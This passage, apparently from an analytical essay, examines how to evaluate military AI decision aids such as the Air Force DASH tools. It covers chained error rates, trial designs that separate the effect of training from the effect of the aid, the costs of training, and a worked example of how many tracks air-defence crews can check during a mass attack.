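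The published figures for this trial compare the software's plans with people's. In the joint error model, they provide evidence about *a* and how well people do alone, but not about *d* or *o*, which an army would need to predict how well people and software do together. One operator's remark that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" suggests that people expected to complete them, but the figures don't show how well they did so.

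In May 2026 the Air Force linked three software tools in sequence to identify objects, match weapons to them and produce plans. Errors can accumulate along the chain. If each tool is right 97 per cent of the time, and any error spoils the result, the chain is right about 91 per cent of the time. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, the chain is right 73 per cent of the time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and completed five or six in that time with the software. Ohlund said data analysis was still under way. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, on a trial reported in September, mentions workload data but gives no performance figures.

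Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that hosts the trials, told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, that a new capability "has got to be measured against something". Comparing people who use the software with people who don't is a sensible way to decide whether to buy it, but it cannot show what a support such as extra training adds. To measure that, an army needs to compare four groups of crews: those with neither the aid nor the extra training, those with only the aid, those with only the training, and those with both.

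Suppose the error rate is 12 per cent with neither training nor the aid, 10 per cent with training only, 5.9 per cent with the aid only and 3.9 per cent with both. A trial that compared only the group that had neither with the group that had both would show a fall of 8.1 points, and readers would probably credit all of it to the aid, although training contributed 2 points. The published accounts of the DASH series describe no such comparison. Henley reports that the tools in the first trial needed minimal training, so the series is poor evidence about what thorough training would do.

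### What supports cost

The aid itself needs continuing work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that officers and industry experts left a 2025 conference stressing the data and the technical and human infrastructure that AI depends on. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* warns that the military must keep updating an AI tool's connections to other tools. This work occupies people who could otherwise analyse test results or build scenarios for crews.

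Training takes time from people who may already be tired. If three crews staff a control station around the clock, each is on watch for 56 hours a week. A weekly four-hour exercise raises their working week to 60 hours, and the extra fatigue could cancel some of what they learn. With a fourth crew, each would be on watch for 42 hours and have time to train, but the army would need a third more operators.

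Those four crews would also need instructors and a simulator. With two instructors per exercise, this would take 32 instructor-hours a week, not counting preparation. If trainees recognise a scenario after about three uses, as Hawley and colleagues estimate, someone has to write about 17 new scenarios a year. An army short of simulators could train crews on their own control station, but the battery might be unable to defend anything during the exercise.

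Training that lowers the joint error rate from 5.9 to 3.9 per cent prevents 20 errors in every 1,000 tracks. Whether this training is worthwhile depends on the traffic. A battery under a busy air route might see 1,000 tracks in days, while one on a quiet coast might take months. The coastal battery could still need the training more if an attack is likely to come without warning, because its crew has less practice.

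Checks can also slow an engagement, and some are not worth the delay. RAND argues that a fast but imperfect plan can be useful, because operators can act on it at once and use the time gained to make a better one. This works well for a drone's flight plan, which someone can change a minute later, but less well for an interceptor launch. A Patriot crew has only a few seconds in which it can abort an interceptor in flight, and an aborted interceptor cannot be reused.

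Excessive checking does the most damage in a mass attack. Suppose an aid labels 12 tracks hostile, but two are friendly aircraft and the other 10 are missiles. The crew has time to check four. For simplicity, assume that every check is correct and every interceptor hits.

| Procedure | Missiles that get through, on average | Friendly aircraft hit, on average | Interceptors spent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
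| Check every track before firing at it | 6.7 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Check none and fire at all | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Check four at random and fire at the rest | 0 | 1.3 | 11.3 |
| Check the four most doubtful and fire at the rest | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Checking everything lets two-thirds of the missiles through, although it looks like the most careful rule. Of the three procedures that stop every missile, the last is the best because it hits no friendly aircraft and uses the fewest interceptors. It does so well only because both friendly aircraft were among the four doubtful tracks. If the aid had ranked them among the clear cases, the crew would have spent its time checking real missiles and would have hit both aircraft.

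An army can measure how many tracks its crews can check before their decisions become worse than the aid's, much as Kaza and colleagues did with volunteers. The commander could then order crews to stop checking everything once an attack exceeds that number. However, an enemy who learns the number could send enough cheap decoys to exceed it, making the defence fire without review while friendly aircraft are in the air.
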